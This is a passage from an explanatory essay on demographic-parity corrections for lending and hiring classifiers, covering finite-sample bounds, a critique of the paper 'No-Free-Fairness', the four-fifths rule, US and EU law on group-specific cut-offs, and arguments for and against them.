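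Reducing the typical largest gap to five points would take about 1,900 records from each group, or 75,000 in total. This may be feasible for a large lender, but not where a group has only a few hundred members in the whole population.

A bank could enforce parity for each characteristic separately. That involves only 11 groups, all larger than the 40 combinations of characteristics. The method of multipliers still works because each constraint adds its own term to a person's value. An applicant's cut-off then contains separate adjustments for sex, ethnicity and age.

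Parity for each characteristic does not guarantee parity for their combinations, however. Suppose a bank approves 70% of the women and 30% of the men in one ethnic group, and 30% of the women and 70% of the men in another. If the four combinations are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for women, for men and for each ethnic group, even though the rates for women and men differ by 40 percentage points within each ethnic group. The user has to decide which groups matter before fitting the correction, and the theorem covers only those groups.

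### Does No-Free-Fairness rule out the guarantee?

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three impossibility results and concludes that learning from finite samples rules out distribution-free fairness guarantees. This does not contradict the theorem, because the paper's central result concerns a different disparity.

Than measures unfairness by a ratio of costs. In the finite-sample theorem, this ratio is the error rate outside a given group divided by the error rate inside it, with the denominator kept at or above c. The theorem states that for any learning method, there is a noise-free population in which this ratio averages at least 1/4.

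The proof works like the example with a million kinds of applicant. The labeled sample covers at most half of the kinds of people outside the group, and the method can only guess for the rest. Its error rate outside the group is therefore at least 1/4 on average. The ratio is also at least 1/4 on average, because its denominator is at most 1.

None of this applies to selection rates, which don't depend on the unseen outcomes that the proof relies on. A bank whose applicants came from Than's worst-case population could make many mistakes and still approve the same share of each group.

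The bound also seems too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. A lower bound of 1/4 still allows a ratio of 1, which corresponds to equal error rates. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for everyone has equal error rates, because its error rate is one half in every group of any population. The construction instead rules out a guarantee of low error.

Than's first theorem covers any non-negative cost and explicitly mentions demographic parity, with a cost of 1 for each approval. But it requires every possible rule to have a positive cost, and refusing everyone has a cost of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to approval rates. It does apply to error rates. If two groups must have equal error rates, the overall error rate can't be lower than the best one achievable in the group that is harder to predict. For the same reason, Than's third theorem, on models too limited to predict well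 for some group, applies to error rates but not to demographic parity.

### Why the four-fifths guideline is not a tolerance of 0.2

Than prefers ratios partly because regulators use them. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule for hiring in the United States, which appears in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate for any group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

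If the highest group's selection rate is r, the guideline allows a difference of at most 0.2r. This limit equals 0.2 only when an employer selects everyone in one group.

| Highest selection rate | Lowest rate within the guideline | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 points |

In the lending example, a tolerance of 0.2 leads to approval rates of 60% and 40%. Their ratio is 0.67, so the classifier would fail the four-fifths test. A tolerance of 0.10 leads to rates of 55% and 45%, with a ratio of 0.82, which passes. The largest tolerance that passes is about 0.11.

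A user who cares about the ratio can enforce it directly. Requiring B's rate to be at least 0.8 times A's is still a linear constraint on the decisions, so the same method applies, and A's cut-off moves 0.8 times as far as B's. In the example, the cut-offs are 0.549 for A and 0.439 for B.

Sampling error at low selection rates is a harder problem. An employer that selects 2% of applicants would need about 9,400 fresh records per group to measure the difference in selection rates with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. To guarantee that margin for fitted cut-offs with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, it would need about 550,000 per group. Than notes that a bound on the difference gives no useful bound on the ratio of the rates when they may be close to zero.

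### Are different cut-offs lawful in US hiring?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination in the United States, makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011). The provision contains no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group.

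The parity correction does this. If a model that scores job applicants counts as an employment-related test, which seems likely, an employer can't lawfully use the correction for sex or race. The provision doesn't mention age or disability, and it doesn't cover loans. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a bank would need legal advice before using separate cut-offs.

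Title VII also pushes employers the other way, toward similar selection rates, through disparate-impact liability, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971 and Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer with very different selection rates could therefore face a claim, but is not allowed to close the gap by shifting scores.

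In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable if it had used them.

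Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact liability. As quoted by the Justice Department, the 2025 Executive Order 14281 rejects such liability insofar as it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. In December 2025, the department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules, which cover recipients of federal funds.

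On June 9, 2026, the department went further with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines, then still in effect, are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In its reading, unequal outcomes matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer needs to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

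The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that it lacks the force of law. CBS News reported that it will probably still make it harder for workers to succeed with complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion also complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

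Federal agencies have continued to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents on June 30. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

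These steps reduce the federal pressure to close gaps in selection rates but leave the ban on adjusting test scores in place, so none of them makes group-specific cut-offs easier to defend.

Using a method that avoids the sensitive attribute at decision time would not necessarily help either. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking practice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A rule that uses only an applicant's features would still be open to that objection if the employer chose its multipliers to close a racial gap.

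### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law treats ethnic origin, religion and health as special categories of personal data, which organisations may normally not process without a specific legal ground. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

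In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so it is worth checking the current wording before relying on the 2024 text.

The permission suits the unlabeled sample well, because the provider needs those records only to fit the correction, but it is less suited to group-specific cut-offs, which require the sensitive attribute of every new applicant for as long as the classifier is in use. Whether different cut-offs are lawful depends on European equality law, not on permission to process the data.

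### The case for and against separate cut-offs

The most obvious objection is that separate cut-offs treat equally promising people differently. In the lending example, the bank refuses an applicant from A with a repayment probability of 0.55 and approves one from B with a probability of 0.45. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) acknowledges that parity is attractive on the surface but objects that it can mean applying a "different and arbitrary rule" to women and men. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar objection to racial preferences in general, arguing that they burden members of other groups, rely on arbitrary categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic", and have no fixed end.

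One argument for separate cut-offs is that the same score may not mean the same thing in every group. When supervisors overlook a third of the good performers in B, members of B have to do better than members of A to pass a common cut-off, and separate cut-offs restore equal treatment. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that the scores are biased.

Rules without separate cut-offs can also be worse for everyone. Suppose the bank must achieve parity but may look only at each applicant's repayment probability. The two groups are equally common between 0.2 and 0.8, so only decisions outside that range can affect the gap. Everyone above 0.8 belongs to A, and everyone below 0.2 belongs to B.

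The most accurate rule that achieves parity under this restriction keeps the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 for mid-range probabilities, but refuses applicants with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 and approves those between 0.1 and 0.2. It adds 875 mistakes per 10,000 applicants, seven times as many as separate cut-offs do, and few people would call it fair. Richer features would usually make this result less extreme, but banning separate cut-offs while requiring equal approval rates can still produce stranger decisions than either would alone.

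In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law on the grounds that it tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Demographic parity doesn't test for this. A model that ranks applicants at random satisfies parity but fails Burrows's test, while one that predicts job performance well may pass her test and still select groups at different rates. An employer concerned with what the job requires would look for a better measure of ability before adjusting the scores from a poor one.

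The complaint that group preferences have no end applies less clearly to a fitted correction, because the size of the shift depends on the current difference between the groups' scores. If the distributions converge, each recalibration produces a smaller shift, and the shift is zero once the uncorrected classifier is within the tolerance. But if they don't converge, the method has no set end date.
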